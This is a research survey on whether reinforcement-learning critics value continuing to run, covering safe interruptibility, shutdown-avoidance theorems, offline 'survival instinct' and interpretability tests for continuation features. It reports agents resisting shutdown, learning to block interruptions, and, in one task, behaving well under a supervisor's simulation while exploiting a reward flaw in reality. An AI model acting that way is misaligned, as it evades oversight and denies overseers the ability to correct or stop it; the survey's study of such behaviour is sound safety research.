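Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still leaves the switch alone, so the behaviour depends on whether the update reflects replaced actions. The whisky results show the drawback of ignoring these replacements, because an agent that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage to its own control. Designers can get the right behaviour in both tasks only if they can choose which action changes to record as overrides and which to record as part of the environment.

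Evolution strategies, which adjust a policy by trying variants of it, also learned to evade supervision. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tasks, a supervisor first simulated the agent and aborted the real run if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning exploited it in both, so the supervisor caught it every time. Empirical Sarsa learned to work in the simulation, where nobody intervened. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended this way.

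Policy-gradient methods such as A2C raise the probability of actions that led to high returns. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives that when something else completely overrides the action, that step contributes nothing to the policy's update. This falls short of safe interruptibility because it covers only the overridden step. The earlier decision to enter the corridor is still trained on a return that includes the halt, which is enough to make the detour look better.

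Two critics trained on the same rewards and interruptions can therefore give different estimates for the same corridor, 0.5 and 1. If a critic's output doesn't change when there is an off switch, that may simply be because of its update rule.

When several agents learn together, one can also learn to prevent interruptions of another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because then Adam never slows it down. The paper shows that agents observing everyone's actions can avoid this problem with a suitable update rule, such as Q-learning's. Agents observing only their own actions also need a signal that marks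 interruptions, so that they can discard the affected experience.

Some engineers train agents to avoid interruptions. In the emergency-stop setting studied by Pronovost and colleagues, a stop gives a reward of −1 and every other step gives 0. Like the critic with a penalty for a falling pole, a critic trained on these rewards would estimate little more than how likely a stop is and how soon it would come. Any behaviour that never triggers a stop gets the maximum total reward of zero. In their example, the supervisor stops a simulated lander when it descends too fast near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid stops learns to stay away from the ground and never lands. To fix this, Pronovost and colleagues also reward the agent for staying close to an earlier policy that already has some ability to land.

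### Learning from a fixed record

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on recorded experience, such as hospital logs. The agent can't try an action and discover that it is worse than estimated, so estimates that are too high can persist, as *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains. Designers respond by lowering the estimated value of actions that the data rarely or never contain, an approach called pessimism. One method subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in that state, so an action with 4 examples gets five times the penalty of one with 100.

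Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that pessimism can keep an agent going even when the reward is wrong. Their simplest case is a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recording stopped early for runs that touched lava, while runs that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. They replaced the true reward in turn with zeros, random numbers and its negative, and each time the agent learned the same policy, which reached the key. An agent that only imitated the data failed.

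The agent prefers longer runs because the method penalises missing steps. Suppose every reward is zero, a full run lasts ten steps, and the method assumes −1 for each step the data do not cover. A run that ends in lava after three steps scores −7 for its seven missing steps, while a run that lasts all ten scores 0, so the agent prefers the longer run although no reward favours it. If longer runs also tend to be better at the task, the agent ends up doing the task.

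Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on simulated robots and on object-handling tasks. In much of the data for Hopper, the one-legged robot from the time-limit experiments, and for a two-legged walker, longer episodes had higher returns because a fall ended the episode. On those data, the more pessimistic algorithms usually learned good policies from wrong rewards, and in a few cases did better than with the true reward. A third robot, halfcheetah, was a natural control because all its episodes last 1,000 steps. Agents trained on its data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Agents trained with wrong rewards also did worse on data that mixed many policies, because such data contain many ways to keep going.

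These results depend on leaving the value of an ending unknown. When Li and colleagues used wrong rewards, they removed the terminal transitions from the hopper and walker data. If those transitions had stayed in, a fall would have been a known outcome worth zero, which could have been attractive under negated rewards. Without them, a fall leads to states the data do not cover, and pessimism gives those states a low estimated value.

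"Survival instinct" is also a slightly misleading name. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the reward it was given, subject to staying in situations the data cover. "Survival" here means staying within the data, which is the same as staying in operation only when the records end at failures. A critic trained this way may give high estimates wherever the agent keeps running, even though the feature behind those estimates tracks how familiar the situation is. Telling the two apart would require testing the critic on endings that are familiar from the data, or on unfamiliar situations in which the agent keeps running.

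Li and colleagues also caution that data may be biased against what the user wants, in which case even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. By the same reasoning, if a company's logs stop at every shutdown, a pessimistic learner may avoid shutdown because it has no data on what follows. It would not have this reason if the logs included many uneventful steps after each shutdown.

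Later work has used the finding mainly as a check on data. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a dataset as unsuitable for testing preference learning if agents do well on it with the same three wrong rewards. Li and colleagues had suggested a similar check, a score that divides the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst return from a wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the worst from a wrong reward is 80, the score is 100 divided by 20, or 5. A high score suggests that good performance on that dataset is weak evidence that the agent learned from reward at all.

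### Goals that training leaves open

Training can also leave the preference undetermined. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and an agent can learn to head for either the coin or the end of the level. Both goals fit everything it experienced, so the difference shows only when someone moves the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply this idea to shutdown. They represent a goal as a reward function and call a goal training-compatible if the trained agent's actions were optimal for that goal in every state visited during training. The agent then enters a new state, where one action is certain to shut it down and the others lead to other states it has never visited. Because training never reached any of these states, swapping their rewards turns one training-compatible goal into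 another.

The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, which is a state that some policy is certain to keep returning to. The agent enters the shutdown state only once, so it collects that state's reward once, but it can collect the recurrent state's reward repeatedly. For example, a robot with γ = 0.9 might have a goal that gives a reward of 10 for being shut down and 1 for each visit to a charging dock. The robot can reach the dock on the next step and return every second step, so the discounted number of visits is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … ≈ 5.26. If nothing else gives a reward, shutting down is better, because it is worth 10 and the dock is worth 5.26. After the swap, shutting down is worth 1 and the dock is worth 52.6, so the robot avoids shutdown.

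The argument works for any recurrent state whose discounted number of visits exceeds 1. If the robot needs 20 more steps to reach the dock, that number falls to about 0.64 and the argument fails. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the number to about 41, so a higher discount factor allows more states to qualify. If n states qualify, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, and no two shutdown-favouring goals share a counterpart. By the theorem, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% if nine states qualify.

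Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

The requirement that rewards not be negative matters for the same reason that the sign of the reward mattered earlier. If a state has a negative reward, the agent receives it again each time it returns to that state, so the exchange no longer guarantees that the agent will stay on.

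The main objection is to the random draw. Thorstad asks what you would do if you found someone's pet albino snake unattended. You would walk away, even though you had never met that exact situation, and you would be hardly less likely to do so if someone pointed out that you could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. Under the random draw, each extra option would make walking away less likely. Thorstad argues that trained networks instead learn features such as theft and ownership and carry them over to new cases, so an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar settings is likely to honour similar ones elsewhere. Thorstad also notes that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that their shutdown setting is common, or that avoiding shutdown in it would be catastrophic.

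Krakovna and Kramar had already called the random draw a simplification and invited others to relax it, but the conclusion does not require exactly equal chances. If each shutdown-favouring goal is k times as likely as each of its n counterparts, the share of goals that avoid shutdown is at least n/(n + k). With n at 9, that minimum is 75% when k is 3 and 50% when k is 9. Thorstad in effect argues that k is very large wherever shutdown resembles something from training. That is plausible for a clear request to a well-trained agent, but less obvious where training contained few shutdowns of any kind. Thorstad accepts the second case as a reasonable concern but points out that the theorem does not establish it.

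Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study the familiar settings that the theorem excludes. Suppose every policy whose return is within some margin of the best shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that, in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within half that margin shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. The exception is an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that the agent can leave. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state. The result predates Thorstad's paper and is not a defence of the random draw, but it supports the view that good shutdown behaviour can carry over when little has changed.

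*ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests the shutdown behaviour of language models, still cites the theorem among the theoretical reasons to expect models to avoid shutdown. But the theorem concerns goals that an agent might have learned, and Krakovna and Kramar did not train a network or examine a critic. The counterparts in their proof also make running worthwhile as a means, because it lets the agent return to a rewarded state. Even if every assumption held, the theorem would not show that a critic contains a continuation feature, or that any network values running as an end.

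## How to test whether a value estimate depends on continuing

The table lists, roughly from weakest to strongest, five ways to test whether a network contains a continuation feature and whether its value estimate depends on it.

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Predicts a quantity, such as time left, from activations | The network contains the information |
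| Input attribution | Divides one value estimate among the inputs | How much each input contributes to the prediction |
| Sparse autoencoder | Splits activations into many separate features | Which features are worth testing |
| Counterfactual edit | Changes one input and holds the rest fixed | The estimate depends on that input |
| Ablation or steering | Removes or adds a feature inside the running network | The output depends on that feature |

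### Probes and their controls

To probe the delivery robot's critic for time left, a researcher labels each recorded step with the number of steps until the robot stops. The researcher then fits a linear regression to predict this label from the critic's activations, and measures how accurate the predictions are on new episodes.

A label taken from a single run is noisy. If the robot has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, its remaining life averages 100 steps, with a standard deviation of almost 100. Even a critic that represented the risk perfectly would predict single runs badly. In a simulator, the researcher can restart the robot from the same state many times and use the average remaining life as the label.

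*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses an environment in which the right answer is always available. Symbols move a machine from state to state. The agent chooses some of the symbols, and the rest are random. In one task, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent sees the symbols but not the state, and earns a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state.

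Several of Allchin's controls would suit a continuation probe. One is to compare accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. If the robot is still running ten steps later in 90% of states, a probe with 95% accuracy has recovered only half of what was left to predict:

(0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5

One precaution is to keep whole episodes together when dividing the data into training and test sets, because neighbouring steps are so alike that a probe could succeed by recognising the episode. Another is to repeat the test on data from random play, since a competent agent may visit only a few kinds of state. Researchers also train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its accuracy on the real labels reflects the probe's flexibility.

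A failed probe also needs a control. Allchin trained the same kind of network directly on the hidden state and found that a recurrent network could represent it perfectly, so the later failures came from reinforcement learning rather than the architecture. In one class of machines, 86 of 103 failed the probe test after reinforcement learning. Most of those agents also earned little reward, but a few earned a high reward without encoding the state, so good performance doesn't prove that an agent has the feature its designers would expect.

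For language models, a probe must also outperform predictions made from the text alone. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) tests whether a model's activations just before an action can be used to predict that it is about to need stored information, and compares these predictions with ones made from observable metadata and from the surface text. A shutdown probe needs the same comparison, because anyone could predict the answer from a prompt that contains the word "shutdown".

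### Why a successful probe can miss what the network uses

The usual error is to treat the presence of information as evidence that the network uses it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how the fitting procedure can make this worse. Many probes minimise prediction error alone. Others add a penalty on large weights, with a strength λ that the researcher chooses. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

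w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another barely varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and an accidental covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the accidental direction dominates the probe. With λ/n at 0.1, they are about 0.45 and 0.01.

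Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, an older language model, by probing for the birth years of named people. To check whether the model used a probe's direction, they took a prompt about one person and replaced the activation along that direction with its value for someone else. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade of birth should move towards the other person's.

| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after the swap |
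|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with the best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe without a penalty fitted birth years best, but swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the model unchanged. The prediction errors were measured on the data used to fit the probes, so they understate the unpenalised probe's error. The swap results don't have this bias, and Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well the swaps work.

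### Time left or progress?

A probe for time left can pass all these checks and still track something else, because time left usually correlates with progress, remaining difficulty and reward to come. As the robot hands over its parcels, it has less time left in its round and less reward to come. A probe could therefore predict time left quite well from a network that represented only the number of parcels left.

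A robot monitor gives a clear example. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, fitted linear probes to the activations of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They wanted to measure task progress, and labelled each step t of a successful run of length T with

1 − t/T

which is the fraction of time remaining. At step 50 of a 200-step run, the label is 0.75. The same labels could have served a study of continuation features.

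The two readings make different predictions when a robot gets stuck, because time passes without progress on the task. The monitor uses this difference to detect failures. If successful runs average 200 steps and the probe still returns 0.75 at step 100, where 0.5 would be normal, the robot has fallen behind and the monitor may raise an alarm. The monitor separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of about 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots. The AUC is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Although the probe was trained on time remaining, it followed the state of the task often enough to detect when progress didn't match elapsed time, so it would have been a mistake to call it a continuation feature.

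Researchers can separate the explanations by varying the factors behind them independently. They can keep the parcels the same and vary the battery charge, or keep the charge the same and vary the deadline. Where they can't intervene, they can compare recorded states that match in progress and expected reward but differ in time left. Matching matters because a critic may rely on signs of progress. Naderi and colleagues found that the Crafter critic uses the agent's inventory as a sign of how much reward is left.

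### Finding value in a network that does not output it

Searching an actor for value estimates is harder, because the actor has no value output to check them against. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried this with agents that played Pong against each other. The agent they studied most had separate networks for choosing actions and estimating value.

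Their main method needed no value labels. Pong is a zero-sum game, so a position worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. They gave the network each moment from both players' viewpoints and trained a probe so that its two outputs would sum to zero. An extra term in the training objective stopped the probe from returning zero for both.

In the late layers of the value network, the probe found directions that resembled value. In the policy network and the early layers of the value network, it often found which side the ball was on or which side it was approaching. Both facts reverse when the players swap viewpoints, so they satisfy the probe's training rule just as value does. A supervised probe, trained on the value network's outputs, found value information in the policy network. But ball position also helps predict those outputs, so this result does not establish that the policy network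 computes value.

Dumas and colleagues present the work as an initial exploration. They did not compare the probes numerically with actual returns or thoroughly test a method for removing the ball features. The critic was a poor reference because it rated most positions as even until the ball had passed the agent. One reader suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing amounts, to see whether the probe's output changes as expected return would.

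An unsupervised search for continuation features would have the same problem. If it only requires opposite outputs for "about to stop" and "about to continue", it may find a feature that tracks the colour of a warning light instead of continuation.

### Attributing a value estimate to its inputs

Input attribution divides the value estimate for one state among the inputs. A common method, Shapley values, measures how much the estimate changes when an input becomes known. An input's contribution is the average of that change over every combination of the other inputs that might already be known. The contributions add up to the difference between this estimate and the average estimate.

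*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that these Shapley contributions explain the critic's predictions, not the agent's behaviour. In one example, an agent occupies one of four cells, and moving north is worth 8 in the two lower cells and 9 in the two upper ones. The prediction is 8.5 when the cell is unknown and 8 when the agent is known to be in the lower row, so the row's contribution is −0.5. Yet north is the best move in every cell, so an agent that could not see its row would do just as well.

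An agent can also need an input that contributes nothing to its value estimate. An optimal noughts-and-crosses player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is always zero and every square's contribution is zero. That includes the two squares that show where the player must block, even though it might lose if it couldn't see them.

Researchers can apply the same method to the policy, but this explains the agent's choices and still not its performance. Beechey and colleagues describe a driver who turns left after seeing a road sign at a junction where both routes are equally short. The sign explains the turn, but the driver would have arrived just as soon without it. The delivery robot's battery gauge could account for much of the critic's estimate without affecting the actor's choices, or the actor could depend on the gauge even though it accounts for none of the estimate.

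Correlated inputs cause a further problem. Many programs fill in a missing input with a value from a randomly chosen state. If the robot has both a battery gauge and a low-battery light, this creates cases in which the gauge reads full and the light is on. Such cases never occurred in training, so the critic's estimates for them may mean little. Drawing the missing value only from states that fit the known inputs avoids impossible combinations, but it can give the light credit even if the critic doesn't use it, because the light helps to predict the gauge. A useful control is to run the method on a critic that has no connection to the light and measure how much credit the light still receives.

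### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds another network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as a low battery. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder needs no labels, so it may reveal a feature related to the agent's continued operation that nobody thought to look for.

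*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a game-playing agent. The autoencoder's training objective is the sum of three terms: the error in rebuilding the activations, a penalty on total feature activity, and the error in predicting the agent's action scores from the features. The last term favours features that keep information relevant to behaviour. A researcher studying a critic could replace the action scores with the value estimate, but this would push the features towards predicting value, so finding that they do would no longer be independent evidence.

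The autoencoder only produces a list of candidate features. A feature that is active just before the robot stops might track the battery, the last parcel or the corridor to the charging dock. The researcher also has to check what the autoencoder leaves out, by passing the rebuilt activations through the rest of the critic and comparing the resulting value estimate with the original. If the estimate no longer falls when the battery is low, the autoencoder has lost the information under study.

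Choosing candidates by their similarity to a probe is unreliable. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the autoencoder's features by how closely they aligned with the probe, then by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's answer. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 features closest to the probe were not among the 100 that most affected the answer.

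### Editing the input and predicting the order

A counterfactual edit tests dependence on continuing directly. The researcher edits many recorded states and writes down in advance how an accurate critic should rank the versions of each state. Naderi and colleagues call this prediction an expected ordering. The score is the share of states in which the critic's estimates match the whole ordering.

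Crossing two edits makes the test more informative. For the robot with γ at 0.9, the correct estimates are as follows.

| | Full battery | Charge for two deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Three parcels | 2.71 | 1.9 |
| One parcel | 1 | 1 |

A low battery should lower the value estimate when the robot has three parcels, but not when it has one. A critic that has only learned that full batteries accompany high returns would probably lower its estimate in both cases.

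Researchers should compare success rates with the rate expected by chance. A critic that ranked versions at random would put two in the right order half the time, three about 17% of the time and four about 4% of the time. A 60% success rate is therefore strong evidence when there are four versions but weak evidence when there are two. Ranking also treats a difference of 0.001 the same as a difference of 1, so researchers should report the sizes of the differences too. A strict ranking can't test the prediction that an edit makes no difference, so for the bottom row of the table, the researcher has to set a tolerance and check that the two estimates agree within it.

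When a researcher removes something from a scene to test the value estimate, the replacement has to be neutral. Naderi and colleagues replaced diamonds with stone in Crafter scenes, but they note that the agent can mine stone too. An edit can also create a scene that never occurs, such as a full gauge with its warning light on, and the estimate may change because the scene is unfamiliar. One control is to make an equally visible change that should not matter, such as repainting a corridor. In a written prompt, a researcher could replace "the server will shut down at five" with "the server will change colour at five".

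Editing an input can show that the value estimate depends on it, but not which part of the network is responsible. To find out whether the edit also changes behaviour, the researcher has to make the same edit to the actor's input and record the actions.

### Changing the activations

Ablation removes a feature from the activations while the network runs, and steering adds one. The researcher then measures the change in the value estimate or, if the intervention is in the actor, in the agent's actions. These methods come closest to showing that the network uses a particular continuation feature.

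An intervention on activations needs to be compared with others of the same size, because pushing activations far enough in any direction will change something. Allchin moved activations along the direction for the hidden state, checked whether the agent's action changed as the machine's rules predicted, and compared the effect with that of a random direction of equal length. The swaps in the birth-year experiment insert values that occur in the network, so they are less likely to produce activations the network wouldn't normally have.

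Tiwari and colleagues removed several sets of features from Gemma. Removing features that ranked highly on both of their lists changed the model's answer for 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing sixteen features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers and mainly affected the probe's own output. Removing sixteen random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changes did not come from a general breakdown.

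Even an ablation that changes a model's output may not have the effect its label suggests. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, which made the model say "False" more often but did not make it more honest. Removing a supposed continuation feature from a critic could likewise lower every value estimate by the same amount, whether or not stopping was at issue.

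In the crossed design, changing the robot's battery feature from full to low should reduce the value estimate from 2.71 to 1.9 when there are three parcels, and leave it at 1 when there is one. If both estimates fall by 0.8, the intervention has probably lowered value estimates in general.

A null result is hard to interpret because the network may also encode the battery level in other features. Removing one set of features may then change the value estimate little, even if the estimate depends on the battery level.

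### Testing for running as an end

All five methods can detect that a critic tracks the risk of stopping, but the critic may track it only because the agent loses reward when it stops. To test whether the critic assigns value to running itself, we need to vary the amount of reward the agent would lose separately from the risk of stopping.

Suppose an agent is stopped with probability q before it can collect the remaining reward R. Let b be any extra value the network assigns to running. Then

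V = (1 − q)(R + b)

A minimal experiment uses two values of R and two of q. The last column shows a network that assigns no value to running but whose estimates are all 2 too high.

| Reward left, R | Stopping probability, q | b = 0 | b = 2 | b = 0, constant error of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

When a reward of 10 is at stake, a 50% risk of stopping halves the estimate whether b is 0 or 2. Estimates of 12 and 6 could come from a network with b = 2, or from one with b = 0 that overestimates the reward as 12. Only the cells with no reward left isolate b. There, the difference between the estimates at no risk and at 50% risk is b/2. A single estimate above zero is not enough, because a constant error could produce it, but that error cancels out in the difference.

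The network's estimates must also reflect that the reward is gone. If it still predicts a reward of 2, it will output 2 and 1, as if b were 2. Crafter is a poor setting for this test because its small health rewards and penalties never run out. A better environment would include many training episodes in which the robot stays on with nothing left to deliver. If the gap between the two cells shrinks as the network trains on more of these episodes, it came from poor generalisation. The gap should remain if the designers rewarded the robot for staying on.

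Two further networks would show whether the test works. One, trained with an explicit bonus of 2 for staying on, should return about 2 and 1 when no other reward remains. The other, trained without a bonus, should return about 0 in both cases. Researchers should also make a red light signal danger for half the networks and safety for the other half. Otherwise they could mistake the critic's response to red for a response to stopping.

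Behaviour alone may not be enough to determine b, the value an agent places on running. Suppose the agent can give up a fixed amount of reward to reduce the shutdown probability q from 0.5 to 0, which gains it (R + b)/2. If R is 10, an agent with b = 0 will give up as much as 5, and one with b = 2 as much as 6. Both will remove the risk of shutdown if the amount is 3, and both will accept the risk if it is 8. Their choices differ only between 5 and 6, where an agent that overestimates the reward would again behave the same as one that values running.

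Behaviour is more informative when R is 0, because an agent with b = 0 should then give up nothing to avoid shutdown, while one with b = 2 should give up as much as 1. If avoiding shutdown requires giving up nothing, the agent with b = 0 has no reason to choose either way and may choose out of habit. Even an agent that gives up a small amount could be doing so out of habit from training, when reward was usually at stake.

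### The Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol

In *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, Altman (2026) claims that the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol (UCIP) can distinguish two types of agent by analysing records of their behaviour. A Type A agent maximises the discounted number of steps it stays alive, so it values continuing to run as an end in itself. A Type B agent maximises task reward and values survival only as a means to that reward.

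The agents move around a ten-by-ten grid that contains a goal and a shutdown trap. UCIP records 100 steps of each run, with seven numbers per step: two for position and one each for action, reward, a safety signal, closeness to the goal, and whether the agent is alive. It encodes these records with a quantum Boltzmann machine, a model that learns patterns through a layer of hidden units. The model uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer.

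UCIP then divides the eight hidden units into two groups of four and calculates the von Neumann entropy of one group,

S = −Tr(ρ log ρ)

where ρ is a matrix that describes the group's possible states and their probabilities, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The entropy is zero when the group is in one definite state and rises as its state becomes more mixed. Altman's hypothesis is that valuing survival as an end ties the parts of the encoding more closely together, which should give Type A agents a higher entropy. The full protocol combines this with other measures, including how stable the encoding is over time, and with filters that reject repetitive behaviour.

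In the main experiment, with 30 runs per class, average entropy was 0.381 higher for Type A than for Type B, and the protocol identified every class correctly. Altman also built agents that mixed the two objectives in eleven proportions, and their average entropy had a correlation of 0.934 with the weight on survival. Individual runs overlapped heavily, though, since the average rose from 0.60 to 0.84 across the whole range while the standard deviation at each setting was between 0.25 and 0.43.

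Altman reports several failures of the protocol. The gap was −0.035 in a one-dimensional corridor without retraining. It also shrank as the grid grew, from 0.863 on a ten-by-ten grid to 0.232 on a twenty-by-twenty grid and 0.0025 on a fifty-by-fifty grid. The protocol wrongly flagged 40% to 75% of mimicry agents and 40% of agents designed to produce high entropy. Altman concludes that the protocol is not ready for deployment.

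The size of the main result also varies widely. A later run with nominally the same settings gave a gap of 0.577. A comparison with 100 runs per class gave 0.241, and a test of different numbers of hidden units gave 0.038 for the same eight units. Altman attributes some of the variation to differences in sample size and training time.

A more basic problem concerns what the entropy measures. The formula that defines the hidden units' energy is, in simplified notation,

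H = −Σ aⱼzⱼ − Γ Σ xⱼ

Here aⱼ is the input to unit j from the recorded behaviour, Γ is a constant, and zⱼ and xⱼ each act on unit j alone, so no term connects one hidden unit to another. *Quantum Boltzmann Machine* (Amin, Andriyash and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the model, includes such terms in its general formula. Removing the connections between hidden units and fixing the visible data gives the same form as Altman's, and the paper describes the hidden units in this case as uncoupled.

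If the software follows the printed formula, the entropy of a group is the sum of the entropies of its four units. This sum measures how mixed each unit is, not how strongly the units are connected. A measure of connection, such as the sum of the two groups' entropies minus their joint entropy, would then be exactly zero for every run.

The reported numbers fit this reading. At Altman's settings, a unit's entropy is highest when its input is zero, at about 0.58, so four units can reach at most 2.33. The corridor averages are just below that, between 2.22 and 2.26, as expected if the corridor data barely affected the units. Higher entropy for Type A agents would then mean that their records affect the hidden units less. That could happen because an agent with no interest in the task spends less time near the goal and collects less reward.

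The comparison with simpler models also has a problem. Altman counts a classical version of the machine, with Γ set to zero, as a failure because it had an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.000. But an AUC of zero means that every Type A run scored below every Type B run, so the score separates the two types perfectly, and reversing its sign would raise the AUC to 1. This result undercuts the claim that the quantum formalism is needed to tell the agents apart.

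UCIP also cannot distinguish agents whose behaviour looks the same, as Altman wants it to, because its encoding is calculated entirely from behaviour. Two agents with the same records would receive the same scores. The records also include a flag for whether the agent is alive, which is close to what a Type A agent maximises. A fair control would be to remove that flag and check whether simple totals, such as steps survived and reward collected, separate the agents as well as UCIP does.

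The protocol never examines an agent's value network, so its results are not evidence about continuation features in critics. A more direct test would train critics on the two objectives and examine them in states where no task reward remains. An accurate critic for a Type B agent would output zero regardless of the risk from the trap, while one for a Type A agent would output lower values as the risk increased.

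## What critics in game-playing agents respond to

Game-playing agents are the easiest place to look for continuation features in a critic, because the researcher sets the rewards, decides what ends an episode and can read the value estimate directly. Studies have tested critics on several kinds of ending, including starvation, lava, buzzsaws and completing a level, and the critics' estimates fall before some endings and rise before others. Testing whether a critic assigns value to running as an end in itself requires varying the remaining reward and the risk of stopping separately. None of the studies does this, so they bear mainly on the first two claims.

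### Hunger and the next meal

In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained simulated animals to find food in a grassy field, which each agent sees through a camera image. The agent has a satiety level between 0 and 100 that falls at a constant rate. Eating some objects adds 10 to 50 points, and eating others subtracts 5 to 25. The reward on every frame equals the agent's current satiety, and the episode ends when satiety reaches zero. An agent that does nothing lasts 200 frames.

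The researchers compared four main designs, which differed in whether the network had a memory and whether it received the agent's satiety as an input. They trained most models for 8 billion frames, with three runs per setting. They then recorded 100,000 frames of play and used linear regression to predict the critic's output from satiety and the number of frames until the agent next ate.

| Agent | Does satiety predict the critic's output? | Does time to the next meal? |
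|---|---|---|
| No memory, no satiety input | No | Strongly |
| No memory, satiety input | Strongly | Less |
| Memory, no satiety input | Yes | Less |
| Memory, satiety input | Strongly | Less |

The two quantities together explained about three quarters of the variance in the critic's output for memoryless agents with the satiety input, and even more on the hardest visual task, where small photographs represented the foods. They explained only a moderate share for agents with memory, and Sokoloski and colleagues concluded that other features of the situation also affected those critics' output.

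The first row of the table follows from the network's input. The camera image contains no satiety gauge, so the same view can occur at a satiety of 20 or 90, and a network without memory has to give both the same estimate. A recurrent network carries information from frame to frame, so it can keep a running total. For example, if satiety falls by half a point per frame, an agent that starts at 60, eats something worth 20 and then walks for 40 frames is back at 60. The current view doesn't show this, but the recurrent network can compute it from the meal and the time since.

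Satiety is a continuation feature in this game because the agent dies without it. The first claim therefore holds, even for the recurrent agents, which were not given this information. The evidence for the second claim is weaker because it comes from a regression rather than from editing the satiety input.

The study cannot test the third claim, because the agent's reward in each frame equals its satiety. An accurate critic would therefore track satiety even if starvation never ended the episode. An agent at zero satiety earns nothing even while alive, so dying loses it only the reward from meals it might still have found. To measure that loss, researchers could train a second group of agents that stay in the game at zero satiety until they next eat. If value estimates fell more steeply near zero satiety in the first group than in the second, the difference would reflect the risk of the episode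 ending.

These agents also show that information can reach the value estimate without improving the actions it could help with. Satiety cannot exceed 100, so eating when nearly full wastes food. Agents with the satiety input often paused in front of food until they were hungrier. Without that input, recurrent agents had critics whose outputs followed satiety, but they wasted more food than memoryless agents. The actor and critic read the same final layer, so the actor had access to the information too.

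### Water, food and the reward that is left

Naderi and colleagues went beyond regression and edited the critic's input. Their Crafter agent has no memory. It earns 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond, plus the small rewards for changes in health. They examined the network after 10 billion training steps and recorded 10,000 episodes with it, about 9.4 million steps in all.

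The water test used states from five steps before the agent drank, with water in view. Each state had eight versions, which combined health of 2 or 9, stored water of 0 or 9, and visible water either kept or replaced with grass. The value of nearby water is the critic's estimate with it minus the estimate without it. For an accurate critic, this difference should be positive, and largest when health and stored water are both low. The food test did the same with cows. The table's last column gives the success rate of a critic that ranked the versions at random.

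| What was edited | Expected result | States | Success | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby water, stored water, health | Water adds most when both levels are low | 9,473 | 82% | 23% |
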